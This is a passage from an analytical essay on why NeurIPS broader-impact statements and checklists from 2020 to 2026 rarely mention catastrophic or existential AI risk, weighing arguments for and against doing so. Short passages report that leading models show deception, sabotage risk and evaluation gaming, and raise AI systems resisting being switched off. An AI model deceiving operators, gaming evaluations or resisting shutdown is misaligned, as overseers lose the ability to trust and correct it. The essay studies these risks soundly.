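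A sharper test would compare how often company and university papers mention catastrophe. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers in industry and academia both gave extinction a median probability of 5%, so if company papers mentioned catastrophe less often, a difference in belief would be an unlikely reason. The text and affiliations are already public, but there are few company papers. If 2% of all statements mentioned catastrophe, the 122 company papers would be expected to include two or three that did, and there would be an 8% chance of finding none even if company authors were as frank as everyone else. Adding the mixed papers gives 735, enough to reveal a large difference but not a modest one.

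Even a clear difference could be hard to interpret. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, about 2% of respondents at universities and research organisations named the environment as their main worry, but almost nobody at companies did. These answers were not going to be published under respondents' names. Either people who care about the environment avoid working for AI companies, or people who work there come to worry about other things. A company author who left energy use out of a statement may therefore not have been worried about it, and the same could be true of catastrophe. Field found industry respondents somewhat more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated (an average of 3.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale), though only about 18 respondents were from industry.

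The most detailed statement of 2020, on GPT-3, also came from a company. But OpenAI was an unusual employer because it openly said it was trying to build artificial general intelligence safely. Its example shows that a company can encourage authors to discuss harm, but it is weak evidence of what happened at other companies. Drafts would be better evidence, especially if they showed what authors cut after internal review.

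### Whether extinction sounded unserious

Authors may have worried less about their employers than about what other researchers would think of them. On this view, extinction sounded like science fiction in 2020, and an author who mentioned it risked not being taken seriously. A doctoral student with one accepted paper would have had more to lose than a famous professor.

First-hand testimony about these reasons for silence is scarce. The closest is a comment by ThomasW, an employee of the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, in reply to a reader whose objection drew on the 2016 survey. ThomasW wrote that surveys can miss what people really think of a field and the people in it, and that the disputed claim rested mainly on Hendrycks's years in the machine learning community. The comment is second-hand evidence from someone whose employer wanted researchers to take catastrophic and long-term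 risks more seriously, and it doesn't describe anyone removing a sentence from a paper.

ThomasW also pointed to the 2016 AI Impacts survey, which summarised Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system may do exactly what people ask for rather than what they want. More than 60% of respondents gave the problem a low priority for the present. The pattern persisted in 2023, when Grace and colleagues found that 54% of respondents called the problem very important or one of the most important in the field, but that respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on than other problems. A researcher can find the argument sound and still think less of people who make it their career.

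In the same survey, 44% of 671 respondents said that people's concerns about future risks from AI come "to a large extent" from misunderstanding AI research, and another 11% said "almost entirely". The survey took place in October 2023, months after many prominent scientists had signed the public statement on extinction, and the proportion could well have been higher in 2020. An author who expected a reviewer with this view had reason to write about a more familiar danger.

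Some reviewers did object to work on long-term risk. One raised the score of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* only after its authors offered to reframe it around a near-term problem. This suggests such work was more vulnerable in review than most, though the reviewer may have had a sincere scientific objection. It makes little difference to an author whether a low score comes from snobbery or scientific doubt.

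Several facts suggest the subject was not taboo. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* appeared in June 2020, the month of the NeurIPS deadline, with extinction as its stated subject. It quotes the 2016 survey, in which 48% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI and only 12% wanted less. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research had published that survey, including its question about extinction, in 2018. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cited Bostrom's and Russell's books in a paper that NeurIPS accepted.

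Most of these examples come from people who specialised in the subject. They had colleagues who admired them for it, so the opinion of other researchers probably mattered less to them. Someone who worked on image compression had no such colleagues and no professional reason to risk other researchers' disapproval.

Another objection is that reviewers saw only the statement submitted with the paper, while the public record contains the final version, which authors could revise after acceptance. Authors who had avoided mentioning catastrophe only because they feared reviewers could have added a sentence about it in the autumn. But few authors would return to a section that had already served its purpose, and future employers would be able to read the final version for years.

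Dietterich and van Erven, the critics in Scientific American, show that a researcher can sincerely reject catastrophic risk as a subject. Both gave their names and their reasons, and van Erven called talk of extinction a "smokescreen" that hides more urgent problems. If either had left the subject out of an impact statement, their views would be enough to explain the omission, without fear or an employer's influence. Their tone also suggests the response that an author who disagreed with them might have expected.

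### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in what they predict about groups of authors, though few of the comparisons have clear results yet.

| Comparison | If authors did not believe in the danger | If employers discouraged the subject | If the subject cost authors status | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private answers and signed statements | Rare in both | More common in private, mainly among company staff | More common in private, in every sector | Many give it a real probability in private, but few name it as their main worry |
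| Company and university papers | No difference, if beliefs are alike | Company papers mention it less | Little difference | Opt-outs and common themes are similar, and mentions of catastrophe need counting |
| Senior and junior authors | No difference, if beliefs are alike | Little difference within a company | Senior authors mention it more | Unknown |
| Papers before and after 2023 | Mentions change only if beliefs do | Little change, unless employers change their minds | More mentions after 2023 | Median belief did not change between 2016 and 2023 |

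Only the comparison with private survey answers has much data, and it is evidence against complete disbelief as the reason for silence. It doesn't show whether pressure from employers or concern about status is the reason, because Grace and colleagues found the same median in industry and academia, and nobody has matched the survey answers to the same people's papers. Researchers could match them with the respondents' permission. At least some respondents might agree, since several hundred of those surveyed in 2023 let AI Impacts thank them by name.

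Tenured professors can't easily lose their jobs over an odd paragraph, so if careers were the main worry, they should have been the frankest. Checking this would mean looking up who wrote each statement and comparing those that mention catastrophe with the rest. It would also mean deciding whose statement it is, since a student often writes the first draft of a paper and a professor approves it. A tenured professor may also cut a sentence to protect the student.

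Few people like to admit that they kept quiet out of fear, so instead of asking authors directly, researchers could use a list experiment, a method social scientists use for sensitive questions. They would show half of the 2020 authors four uncontroversial reasons for leaving out a harm, such as lack of time, and ask only how many apply. The other half would see the same four plus "I thought it would damage my reputation". If the first group reported 1.5 reasons on average and the second 1.6, about 10% of authors had held back for that reason, and none of them would have had to admit it individually. Detecting a share that small would take about a thousand people in each group, who could be hard to recruit because most authors spent less than two hours on the statement itself.

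The comparison over time can be made without anyone's cooperation. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* describes extinction from AI as having moved "from the margins to mainstream" scientific and policy debate. Researchers' median estimate of its probability stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023, so a rise in mentions after 2023 would suggest that the subject had become more respectable, not that more people believed in the danger. The main complication is that researchers also began to expect advanced AI sooner. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, which makes the danger easier to call foreseeable.

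## The harms listed in NeurIPS checklists and ethics rules since 2021

Comparisons of papers from before and after 2023 also need to allow for changes in what the organisers asked. Since 2021 authors have filled in a checklist instead of writing a required statement, and the organisers have published several lists of harms for them to consider. Injury, weapons and security holes are on most of these lists, but human extinction is on none.

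### From a statement to a checklist

The four programme chairs of the 2021 conference concluded from the 2020 authors' feedback and the December workshop that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they wrote about it. As Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, the chairs combined questions about societal impact, research ethics and limitations with questions from an older reproducibility checklist. They put the combined form in the paper template, hoping that authors would see it while they were still writing. Most authors probably open the template only after finishing their experiments, so they would still see the form late in their projects.

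In the 2021 template, NeurIPS asked, "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" The organisers no longer asked about benefits. Every author had to complete the checklist, but the chairs said that "no" was sometimes an acceptable answer and not a ground for rejection. They also promised to tell reviewers to reward authors for being open about possible harm, which addressed Hullman's worry that an honest warning might count against a paper.

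Any discussion of harm in the main text now counted towards the page limit. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to give priority to societal impact when using the extra page, but authors could also use it for another experiment, which reviewers were more likely to value. Liu and colleagues found that the median discussion in the main text had 113 words, down from just under 140 in 2020, and that 29% of the papers with a discussion had some or all of it in an appendix.

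The chairs' examples of harm were disinformation, surveillance, the environmental impact of training huge models, and problems with fairness, privacy and security. Authors had already written about most of these in 2020 without such a list.

### The official lists

A committee of AI ethicists, machine learning researchers and two legal scholars wrote longer ethics guidelines for the same conference, starting from the guidance given to the 2020 ethics reviewers. Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines*, wrote that until then no public guidelines had told authors what counted as an ethical problem in a submission. (This is Samy Bengio, not Yoshua Bengio.) They expected authors to "see the big picture" and to comment on "foreseeable applications of their work", which kept the ambiguous word "foreseeable" from 2020.

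The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) adapted these guidelines for its own authors. Its version lists seven harms: injury to living beings, accidents and security holes, violations of human rights, loss of livelihood, surveillance, severe environmental damage, and deception. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* lists almost the same seven and adds an eighth.

According to Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, the organisers had added the eighth item in 2022. It concerns methods that someone could misuse or modify "to produce contradictory results". The phrase is puzzling, but the example makes it clearer. Machine learning for drug discovery can also help people design biochemical weapons, because a program that predicts which molecules are poisonous so that chemists can avoid them will also help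 someone who is looking for poison. No other item on any of the lists mentions a weapon designed to poison or infect people.

The 2023 guidelines also come closest to addressing loss of control. One of their general principles is that developers should be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The US Department of Defense had adopted a nearly identical sentence for its own AI systems in 2020. The principle applies to both a malfunctioning drone and a system that resists being switched off, but the guidelines don't mention the second possibility.

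NeurIPS adopted a Code of Ethics before its 2023 conference. *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, by Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, describes it as an initial version that would evolve. The Code lists eight areas of particular concern: safety, security, discrimination, surveillance, deception and harassment, the environment, human rights, and bias. Under safety, authors should consider "foreseeable situations" in which people could use their technology to "harm, injure or kill". NeurIPS also refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons deadlier.

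The table compares these documents with the examples in the 2026 checklist. The organisers' 2025 rules on societal impact refer authors to the checklist and have no separate list.

| Harm | 2021 guidelines, as adapted by TMLR | 2023 reviewer guidelines | Code of Ethics | 2026 checklist examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury or weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a ban on some weapons research | No |
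| Serious accidents | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Security holes | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Security considerations" |
| Discrimination | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Surveillance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deception | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Environmental damage | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lost jobs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Chemical or biological weapons | No | One example | Only in the reading list | No |
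| Cyberattacks carried out with AI | No | No | No | No |
| Loss of control | No | Partly, switching off faulty systems | No | No |
| Irreversible harm | No | No | No | No |
| Mass death or extinction | No | No | No | No |

The rules mostly concern security weaknesses that a new system might introduce. The NeurIPS Code also requires authors who expose a weakness in someone else's system to follow the owner's disclosure procedure. Security holes and cyberattacks need separate rows because neither rule quite covers a model that can break into other people's computers.

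Authors can write about harms that aren't listed, since TMLR and NeurIPS both call their lists non-exhaustive. The Code sets no upper limit on the number of people a technology might "kill", so an author who thought a method could help a terrorist start a pandemic would have to consider it under safety. The Code doesn't mention extinction, but it also omits lost jobs, a respectable concern that Hecht and colleagues had included, so the omission doesn't prove that its drafters thought extinction a disreputable subject. Seventeen people are credited with the Code, including Thomas Dietterich, the critic of the AI Impacts survey, but the announcement doesn't describe what any of them wanted to include.

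The checklists and ethics rules cover large-scale misuse much more than catastrophe. Mass surveillance appears throughout them, and the NeurIPS Code of Ethics covers impersonating public figures to influence politics. None of them mentions existential risk, and whether they cover long-term risk depends on how an author interprets "foreseeable".

TMLR's guidelines and the 2023 NeurIPS guidelines acknowledge the single-paper problem in a shared passage, but they don't tell authors what to do about it. TMLR's guidelines also tell authors to discuss consequences "while avoiding excessive speculation", a phrase that the 2023 NeurIPS version lacks. Many authors would probably consider a discussion of extinction too speculative under that rule.

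### A direct path to harm

The tenth of the 16 questions in the NeurIPS (2026) checklist template is about broader impacts. The organisers expect many papers to be basic research without a particular application, but they say authors should mention any harmful application to which there is "a direct path". For example, a team that improves image generators can reasonably mention deepfakes, but a team with a generic algorithm for training neural networks need not mention that it might help others train deepfake models faster.

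This test is sensible for deepfakes. A slightly faster training method makes little difference to someone who can already produce a fake video, and repeating the same remark about deepfakes in thousands of papers would help nobody. For catastrophic risk, the test has the same weakness as the 2020 exemption for general work, because a better training algorithm is close to what people who fear advanced AI would most want an author to discuss. The present exemption is narrower in one way, since it requires authors to look for a direct path to harm, but it also excuses them from discussing some harms they can foresee.

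The organisers ask authors to consider three situations: the technology works as intended, people use it as intended but it gives incorrect results, or someone misuses it. An AI system that pursues a goal its developers didn't want doesn't clearly fit any of them. The second is closest, but "incorrect results" suggests an error such as a wrong diagnosis more than a system acting against its owner.

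The question has two versions. In the template, authors must say whether they discuss both positive and negative impacts. In an April 2026 copy of the separate guidance, NeurIPS asks only about negative impacts, and only "if appropriate for the scope and focus" of the paper. The difference may be an oversight, but it matters a little to anyone counting the answers, because a paper that discusses only harms would get a "yes" under the guidance and arguably a "no" under the template.

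### Safeguards for risky releases

The eleventh question is the most relevant to large-scale misuse. Authors must say whether they describe safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with "a high risk for misuse", such as language models, image generators and datasets collected from the web. The organisers suggest making users agree to usage rules or restrictions before getting access, or adding safety filters. Authors who release images from the web should describe how they avoided unsafe ones.

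The question about safeguards is more practical than the one about broader impacts because authors can decide whether to put a model online, even if they have no idea what society will do with language models in ten years. It is also based on a rule in the Code of Ethics that such models "should be released with necessary safeguards".

But the organisers don't define high risk. They don't ask authors to test whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or develop a pathogen, or how much harm a user could do if the safeguards failed. Authors decide for themselves whether their model is risky, and can answer "N/A" if they think it isn't. The suggested measures also vary in strength. A usage agreement may deter a careless student, but it won't stop a criminal who is willing to lie. The question also doesn't point out that authors generally can't recall a model once people have downloaded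 it.

The checklist question about safeguards covers only what authors release. It might not apply to a paper that explains a dangerous technique in full but releases no model or dataset, and the author would then have to address the danger under broader impacts or the Code of Ethics. The organisers admit that effective safeguards are difficult and ask only for a "best faith effort".

### What authors named in 2021

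Liu and colleagues coded 231 statements that authors wrote in response to the first version of the checklist. In 33 of them (14%), authors warned about "malicious", "adversarial" or "nefarious" users. Deepfakes, fake news and surveillance came up repeatedly.

At least one team wrote that its work could aid the development of biochemical weapons. Its paper was about neural networks that analyse molecules, so the method could be applied to weapons fairly directly. The paper appeared the year before the organisers added their own example about drug discovery. Another team, whose paper was on AI agents that cooperate with people, warned that what AI systems do might not match what people value. It proposed using data on human preferences to adjust and filter the agents before deployment. Liu and colleagues cite a third paper for a warning that bad actors could manipulate people. One of its co-authors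 was Stuart Russell, who had long warned about losing control of AI.

These examples show that authors could raise such worries in a NeurIPS paper, and that some did so without being required to. They are poor evidence of how often authors did so. Liu and colleagues coded how authors assigned responsibility, not every harm the authors named, so the sample may contain other mentions of weapons or misalignment. If it contained exactly one statement about biochemical weapons, the rate would be 0.4%, or about three among all 768 impact discussions the team found in the 2021 papers.

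Liu and colleagues were struck by how casually authors mixed harms of very different severity. They argue that an author who mentions chemical weapons without explaining why the benefits outweigh that danger gives readers good reason to doubt the value of the work. The complaint is fair, but it could encourage a cautious author not to mention chemical weapons at all.

They also thought that authors focused too much on malicious users and should consider harm from well-meaning ones. This applies to catastrophic risk too. A terrorist with a pathogen intends harm, but loss of control would more likely start with a developer who meant no harm, so a search for "malicious" would miss that scenario.

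Authors kept other old habits. Although the organisers had asked only about negative impacts, 36% of the statements discussed positive ones, nearly always alongside a harm. Authors said in 8% of statements that theoretical work had no societal impact.

### What ethics reviewers asked for

Liu and colleagues also read all 96 publicly available ethics reviews from 2021, which covered 50 papers. They couldn't read the reviews of another 215 papers, because NeurIPS had rejected these and their authors hadn't made the reviews public. Reviewers might have raised concerns about catastrophe more often for the rejected papers, so the public reviews don't show how common these concerns were overall.

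About 70% of the reviews raised questions that required some ethical judgement. These concerned bias, datasets with a questionable history, privacy, surveillance and the environmental cost of large models. Another 22% dealt with breaches of policy, such as missing approval for a study of people or animals, or a missing discussion of societal impact. One reviewer feared that white supremacists might use voice conversion software for racial harassment. Another thought that marketers and the police would be interested in a system that could identify chess players from their moves. Liu and colleagues report no theme of mass death, extinction or loss of control, and they quote no mention of these. Their categories could have missed a single remark, as in the 2020 sample, but reading all 96 reviews to check would take only a day or two.

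Reviewers mostly asked for more text. They recommended additions in 67% of the reviews and removals in 6%, such as cutting an experiment that predicted whether people were attractive. In 51% of the reviews they asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and in 27% to reduce the harm. Authors responded to 56 of the reviews and were willing to adopt at least some of the suggestions each time, so an author would probably have added a paragraph on catastrophic misuse if a reviewer had asked for one.

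Some reviewers also used the single-paper argument. In 14 reviews, they described the problem as affecting the whole subfield or field, sometimes as a reason not to reject the paper. One noted that malicious people could misuse a type of image generator, but thought this was hardly unique to the paper and should not prevent its acceptance. That seems right as a decision about one paper, but it also means that the ethics review, like the impact statement, had no obvious place for a danger that many papers create together.

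### Which papers reach an ethics reviewer

A paper usually gets an ethics review only if a technical reviewer flags it. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions that year. In an experiment, two separate committees reviewed each of 882 papers. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers on average, so reviewers did better than chance, but not by enough to make the flags dependable. Whether a paper was flagged for a rare concern such as engineered pathogens would depend heavily on who reviewed it.

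The chairs accepted eight papers subject to ethical conditions and rejected one because its authors couldn't have fixed the problems in time. Ethics reviewers also disagreed, often about whether a paper had any ethical issue.

The chairs searched submissions for certain words to find papers that reviewers had missed. Luccioni and colleagues list surveillance, facial recognition and biometric data generation as examples from 2022. These subjects had needed extra scrutiny before, so the search was good at finding more papers like those already known to raise concerns. It would have missed a paper on designing toxins unless the full list included other terms.

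The flagging form has the same limitation. In 2021 reviewers chose among seven areas, from privacy to legal compliance, and a danger of mass death would presumably have gone under "inappropriate potential applications and impact". For the 2023 conference, NeurIPS (2023) reports that reviewers flagged 395 main-track papers, including 122 for bias, 91 for privacy and 76 for inappropriate applications. These counts do not show whether any of the 76 flags for inappropriate applications concerned a catastrophic risk.

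The share flagged for bias rose from 13% in 2022 to 31% in 2023. (The chairs give 33.7%, apparently because they divided by the previous year's total.) Part of the rise came from a change in the form. In 2022 reviewers left the area blank or chose "I don't know" for many papers, but in 2023 they had to pick at least one area. The rise therefore doesn't show that bias became twice as important to reviewers.

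The 2022 ethics chairs preferred educating authors to punishing them. Luccioni and colleagues wrote that the conference should establish norms about harms and dual uses (uses of the same technology for good and bad ends) and should not penalise authors for advancing important research. Authors could therefore discuss misuse fairly frankly, but they also faced little risk of a penalty for ignoring it.

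### ICML's stock sentence

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another of the field's largest meetings, later introduced a rule much like the one NeurIPS had dropped. In early 2024, Jessica Hullman's *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* quoted ICML's new instructions, which required authors to include a broader impact statement in a separate section that did not count toward the page limit. ICML described the statement in almost the same words as the 2020 NeurIPS call.

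ICML also supplied a text for authors with little to say. Authors who use it state that the paper's goal is to advance machine learning and that the work has many potential societal consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Hullman joked that authors would think this anyway: their work was terribly important, but unfortunately they were out of space.

In 2020, NeurIPS offered a stock sentence that authors could use to state that their work had no foreseeable consequences. An author who expected AI to cause a disaster could hardly have used it honestly for a paper on making AI more capable. The same author could honestly use ICML's sentence, which lets authors acknowledge consequences without naming them. ICML's sentence is probably more accurate for most papers, but readers learn even less from it about what the author believes. ICML did warn authors to consider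 whether something deserved more discussion, since the stock text would be visible if a reviewer later flagged the paper.

Hullman proposed that authors discuss harms in their review of related research and cite existing critical work instead of improvising. This could help especially with catastrophic risk, because an author short of time could cite someone who has already tried to explain how a method could lead to disaster. A commenter objected that authors would paste in the same few citations regardless of quality, and would keep citing early papers long after better ones had appeared. Authors' use of stock text in 2020 suggests that this would happen quite often.

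### More recent papers

Specialists now discuss catastrophic misuse openly at NeurIPS. Turner (2026) describes one workshop in *Videos from NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI*. Russ Altman spoke on governance options for AI biosecurity and Yoshua Bengio on technical safeguards. Other participants presented work on how people might get around the protections in models trained on DNA. By contrast, no panel title at the 2020 workshop on broader impacts mentioned catastrophe.

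Ordinary papers may not have changed as much. People who attend a biosecurity workshop already consider the danger worth studying, just as alignment researchers did in 2020. A better test would be how often researchers mention weapons or cyberattacks in ordinary papers on protein design or code generation.

A bachelor's thesis from Delft suggests how hard that would be to measure. For *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers* (2026), Wielinga and four other annotators answered the checklist questions for about 80 papers from the 2024 conference, as did a language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. On broader impacts, the model agreed with the annotators only about 65% of the time. It often answered "no" because a paper had no section with that title, although its authors discussed societal effects elsewhere. The annotators also agreed with each other less on this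 question than on more factual ones. The thesis records whether authors discussed impacts, not which harms they named, so it can't show whether mentions of catastrophe have become more common.

The freedom that authors gained in 2021 therefore makes their statements harder for researchers to find. In 2020, researchers could extract nearly every statement by looking for one heading. Now they have to search whole papers, and the conference accepts more than twice as many. The completed checklist may offer a shortcut, because authors must publish it with the final paper and, if they answer "yes", say which section contains the discussion. Wielinga removed the checklists before giving the papers to the model so that the answers wouldn't influence it. Someone who wanted to count mentions of catastrophe should instead start from the answers to the tenth and eleventh questions, then search the rest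 of each paper, because some papers, such as the one on learned tool libraries, discuss future risks in another section.

### The rule in December 2026

NeurIPS doesn't require a section on broader impacts. In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) says authors should "still consider any potential negative societal impacts" and may discuss them anywhere in the paper, but the discussion must fit within the nine-page limit for the main text. NeurIPS (2025) gave the same instructions.

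The checklist is compulsory, and the organisers reject papers that omit it without reviewing them. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" to each question and add a sentence or two of justification. If they answer "no" or "N/A" on broader impacts, they should explain why the work has no societal impact or why the paper doesn't address it. Neither answer is generally grounds for rejection.

Reviewers can use the checklist as one factor in their evaluation, and the organisers still ask them to reward openness about harm. But the main criteria in NeurIPS (2026) are quality, clarity, significance and originality. A paper is significant if other researchers or practitioners are likely to use or build on its results, so a paper that made AI systems much more capable would score well on significance however dangerous it was.

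If a reviewer suspects a breach of the Code of Ethics, specialists may comment on the paper, and in extreme cases the programme chairs can reject it on ethical grounds. The 2026 handbook's version of the Code has the same eight areas of concern as the Code's separate web page, but tougher penalties. NeurIPS can investigate a paper after publication, withdraw its published status and inform the authors' employers. NeurIPS (2026) also now requires standardised information on how authors made a dataset, its limits and how people should use it, partly to reduce misuse.

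An author who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe can write about it under any of these rules. If the paper presents a general training method, the author can instead answer "N/A" and add one sentence about basic research.

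## Whether papers should discuss catastrophic risk

An author who fears an AI catastrophe may still answer "N/A" in good faith. Several researchers have published decent arguments for keeping the subject out of ordinary papers. There are also good arguments for including it, but they support asking some authors about catastrophe much more strongly than asking all of them.

### The case for leaving it out

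Researchers may know how a training method works but have no idea how armies, criminals or later AI systems will use it. Hullman, who helped to write two of the studies of impact statements, sees a contradiction in the requirement. Its supporters think that consequences are hard to see without careful thought, yet they expect people who have never thought about consequences to describe them well. Statements about catastrophic risk are even harder to get right, because experts disagree so widely that reviewers have nothing to check them against. Field contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who considers it effectively zero.

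Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, three academics in Montreal and a Google vice president, give a fuller argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They will forecast AI in the near term, but think the unknowns then grow exponentially, which makes it impractical to plan around distant forecasts. Face recognition, by contrast, already lets governments track people. Researchers have documented that harm and proposed remedies, so a paragraph about it could help people alive today.

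Richards and colleagues also argue that attention is finite, so making extinction a priority may weaken work on known harms, while work on known harms does not increase the danger of extinction. They object specifically to making researchers fill in questionnaires about existential risk, which might keep researchers from asking whether their results are reproducible or whether their models reinforce social biases.

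Skeptics also expect plenty of warning. Species have wiped out others by competing for resources, hunting them, or changing their environment. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and raw materials, and they can't hunt anyone unless governments give them weapons. To operate without people, they would first need automated mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories. Building all that would take a long time, and people could intervene at each step. If this is right, an author loses little by waiting to discuss catastrophic risk until the danger is closer.

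The essay gives a much better reason for leaving out extinction than for leaving out catastrophe. Richards and colleagues argue against making rogue superintelligence a global priority, though they want some research on it to continue. They also accept that flawed and not very intelligent AI could kill millions of people, for example if someone built it into an autonomous nuclear weapons system. By their own argument, an author whose work might end up in such a system should mention that possibility.

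If each team behind the 21,575 valid submissions to NeurIPS in 2025 had spent one hour on a question about catastrophe, the total would have been about twelve years of full-time work. That is a small amount of time for a field this size, but it would be worth spending only if the answers were useful rather than stock text.

The objection that such discussion is speculative has weakened somewhat since 2023. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, gathered more than 300 researchers just before NeurIPS 2025. Its account of the meeting, *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, says leading models already exhibit deception, sabotage risk and evaluation gaming (behaving well to pass a test). The British government's AI Security Institute presented ten papers at the conference, on subjects ranging from safeguards against misuse to "emerging loss-of-control risks", according to UK AISI's *UKAISI at NeurIPS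 2025* (2025). Workshop organisers warned in NeurIPS's *Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* (2025) that people could misuse drug discovery tools to design new pathogens and toxins. So an author in 2026 who writes that a model might deceive its operators is describing something that researchers study in existing systems. Claiming that such deception would lead to mass death still requires a forecast, and Richards and colleagues still have a point about that claim.

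### The case for including it

Engineers who assess dangerous plants don't rank risks by likelihood alone. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, borrow a formula from that work:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability ÷ Ability to cope

The multiplication signs only indicate that the factors interact. A chemical company can reduce the hazard by using milder chemicals, the exposure by building far from towns, and the vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. The last term, ability to cope, covers recovery. It might be zero if people lost control of a very capable AI system, and Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that the risk of a permanent catastrophe is "limitlessly great".

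Richards and colleagues reject this reasoning and compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell is infinitely bad, however unlikely. They are right that an infinite harm ends the discussion, because it outweighs everything else at any probability above zero. But severity also matters when the numbers are finite, as with the 530 expected deaths in the invented example of an average paper's share of the risk. Authors could weigh likelihood and severity together, as the GPT-3 team set out to do for misuse.

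Hendrycks and Mazeika have a better version of the argument, which uses "nines" of reliability. If a system avoids failure with probability p, it has k nines, where

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

On one view, even small reductions in an already small existential risk are worth writing about. A 99% success rate has two nines and 99.9% has three, so each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely. For most products, another nine eventually isn't worth paying for. But if the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe fell from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the expected time until one occurred would grow from 1,000 years to 10,000, and the next nine would multiply it by ten again.

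Richards and colleagues assume that people will stop when they see warning signs. Yoshua Bengio, Hinton and colleagues doubt this in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023). They argue that companies and armies could gradually hand over control to AI systems, without any machine seizing it, because those that pay people to check an AI system's decisions may lose out to rivals that don't. The world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and they think there may be less time to respond to AI. They also argue that researchers need not choose between present and future harms, because the two often share mechanisms and remedies. The two groups have some common ground here, because Richards and colleagues also support work on detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems, partly because it would help straight away.

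Another argument for discussing catastrophic risk applies to papers on general methods, which the NeurIPS rules tend to excuse. Later systems inherit these methods, and safety is hard to add afterwards. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of the early Internet, whose designers left security out of many protocols, which still causes problems for users. They also cite an estimate that people make about 75% of safety-critical decisions early in a system's development. But that figure comes from a 1984 report on acquiring aircraft. Unlike aircraft designers, researchers who develop a new optimisation algorithm usually don't know what it will be used to build.

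Discussing catastrophic risk in papers could also help researchers coordinate. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* quotes Jason Matheny, who in 2007 called extinction risks market failures because a person who invests in reducing them gets no perceptible benefit. Since nobody has much reason to act alone, researchers have to act together, which is hard to do about a danger none of them has written about. A published statement won't produce an agreement, but it takes little effort to write and shows other researchers that somebody is worried.

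Not every paper that omits catastrophic risk is at fault. An author with a new theorem about regression had no special knowledge of catastrophe in 2020 and would have added nothing by mentioning it. The alignment researchers and the GPT-3 team had more reason to discuss it, because they knew the arguments and their work bore directly on more capable systems. For cases in between, *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a Partnership on AI white paper on responsible publication, sensibly suggests that authors' duty to consider the consequences grows with the size of their paper's contribution.

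### The x-risk form

Hendrycks and Mazeika turned their reasoning into a questionnaire, the "x-risk sheet". It has 15 questions, of which seven require written answers and eight are checkboxes. A ticked box generally counts against the paper, though no single answer determines whether the work reduces existential risk.

They completed the form for five existing papers. One introduced a widely used kind of adversarial training, which makes an image classifier harder to fool by training it on pictures altered to mislead it as much as possible within a set limit. The table shortens the questions and answers.

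| | Question | Answer for adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How does the work aim to reduce existential risk? | It could stop a powerful AI from exploiting flaws in its stated goal |
| 2 | Which dangers does it reduce directly? | Badly specified goals, and AI that games them |
| 3 | Which factors does it improve indirectly? | Layered defences, monitoring tools, the cost of safety features, safety culture |
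| 4 | In what future scenario could it prevent sudden, large-scale loss of life? | An AI with power over human lives finds a way to score well without doing what people want |
| 5 | Are the results fragile? | Not ticked |
| 6 | Is it implausible that a machine could do this much better than people? | Ticked |
| 7 | Does it depend on human reliability or hand-built features? | Not ticked |
| 8 | Does it trade off against capabilities or profit? | Ticked |
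| 9 | How does it improve safety more than capabilities? | It lowers ordinary accuracy and makes training dearer |
| 10 | How might it hasten capabilities or existential risk? | This method doesn't, but related work has improved language models |
| 11 | Does it advance usual capability tasks? | Not ticked |
| 12 | Does it help with general goals such as prediction, planning or efficiency? | Not ticked |
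| 13 | Does human skill at the task track general ability or education? | Not ticked |
| 14 | Does the safety gain come from a capability gain? | Not ticked |
| 15 | What else is uncertain? | The costs may fall, and the gains in language models look like a one-off |

The sixth question is whether the work will still matter later. If people are already about as good at a task as any machine could be, a future human-level AI may solve the problem without today's research. The eighth is about competition, since companies will tend to drop a safety method that makes their products worse unless the law requires it. Hendrycks and Mazeika ticked that box for adversarial training and noted that most practical image classifiers don't use it.

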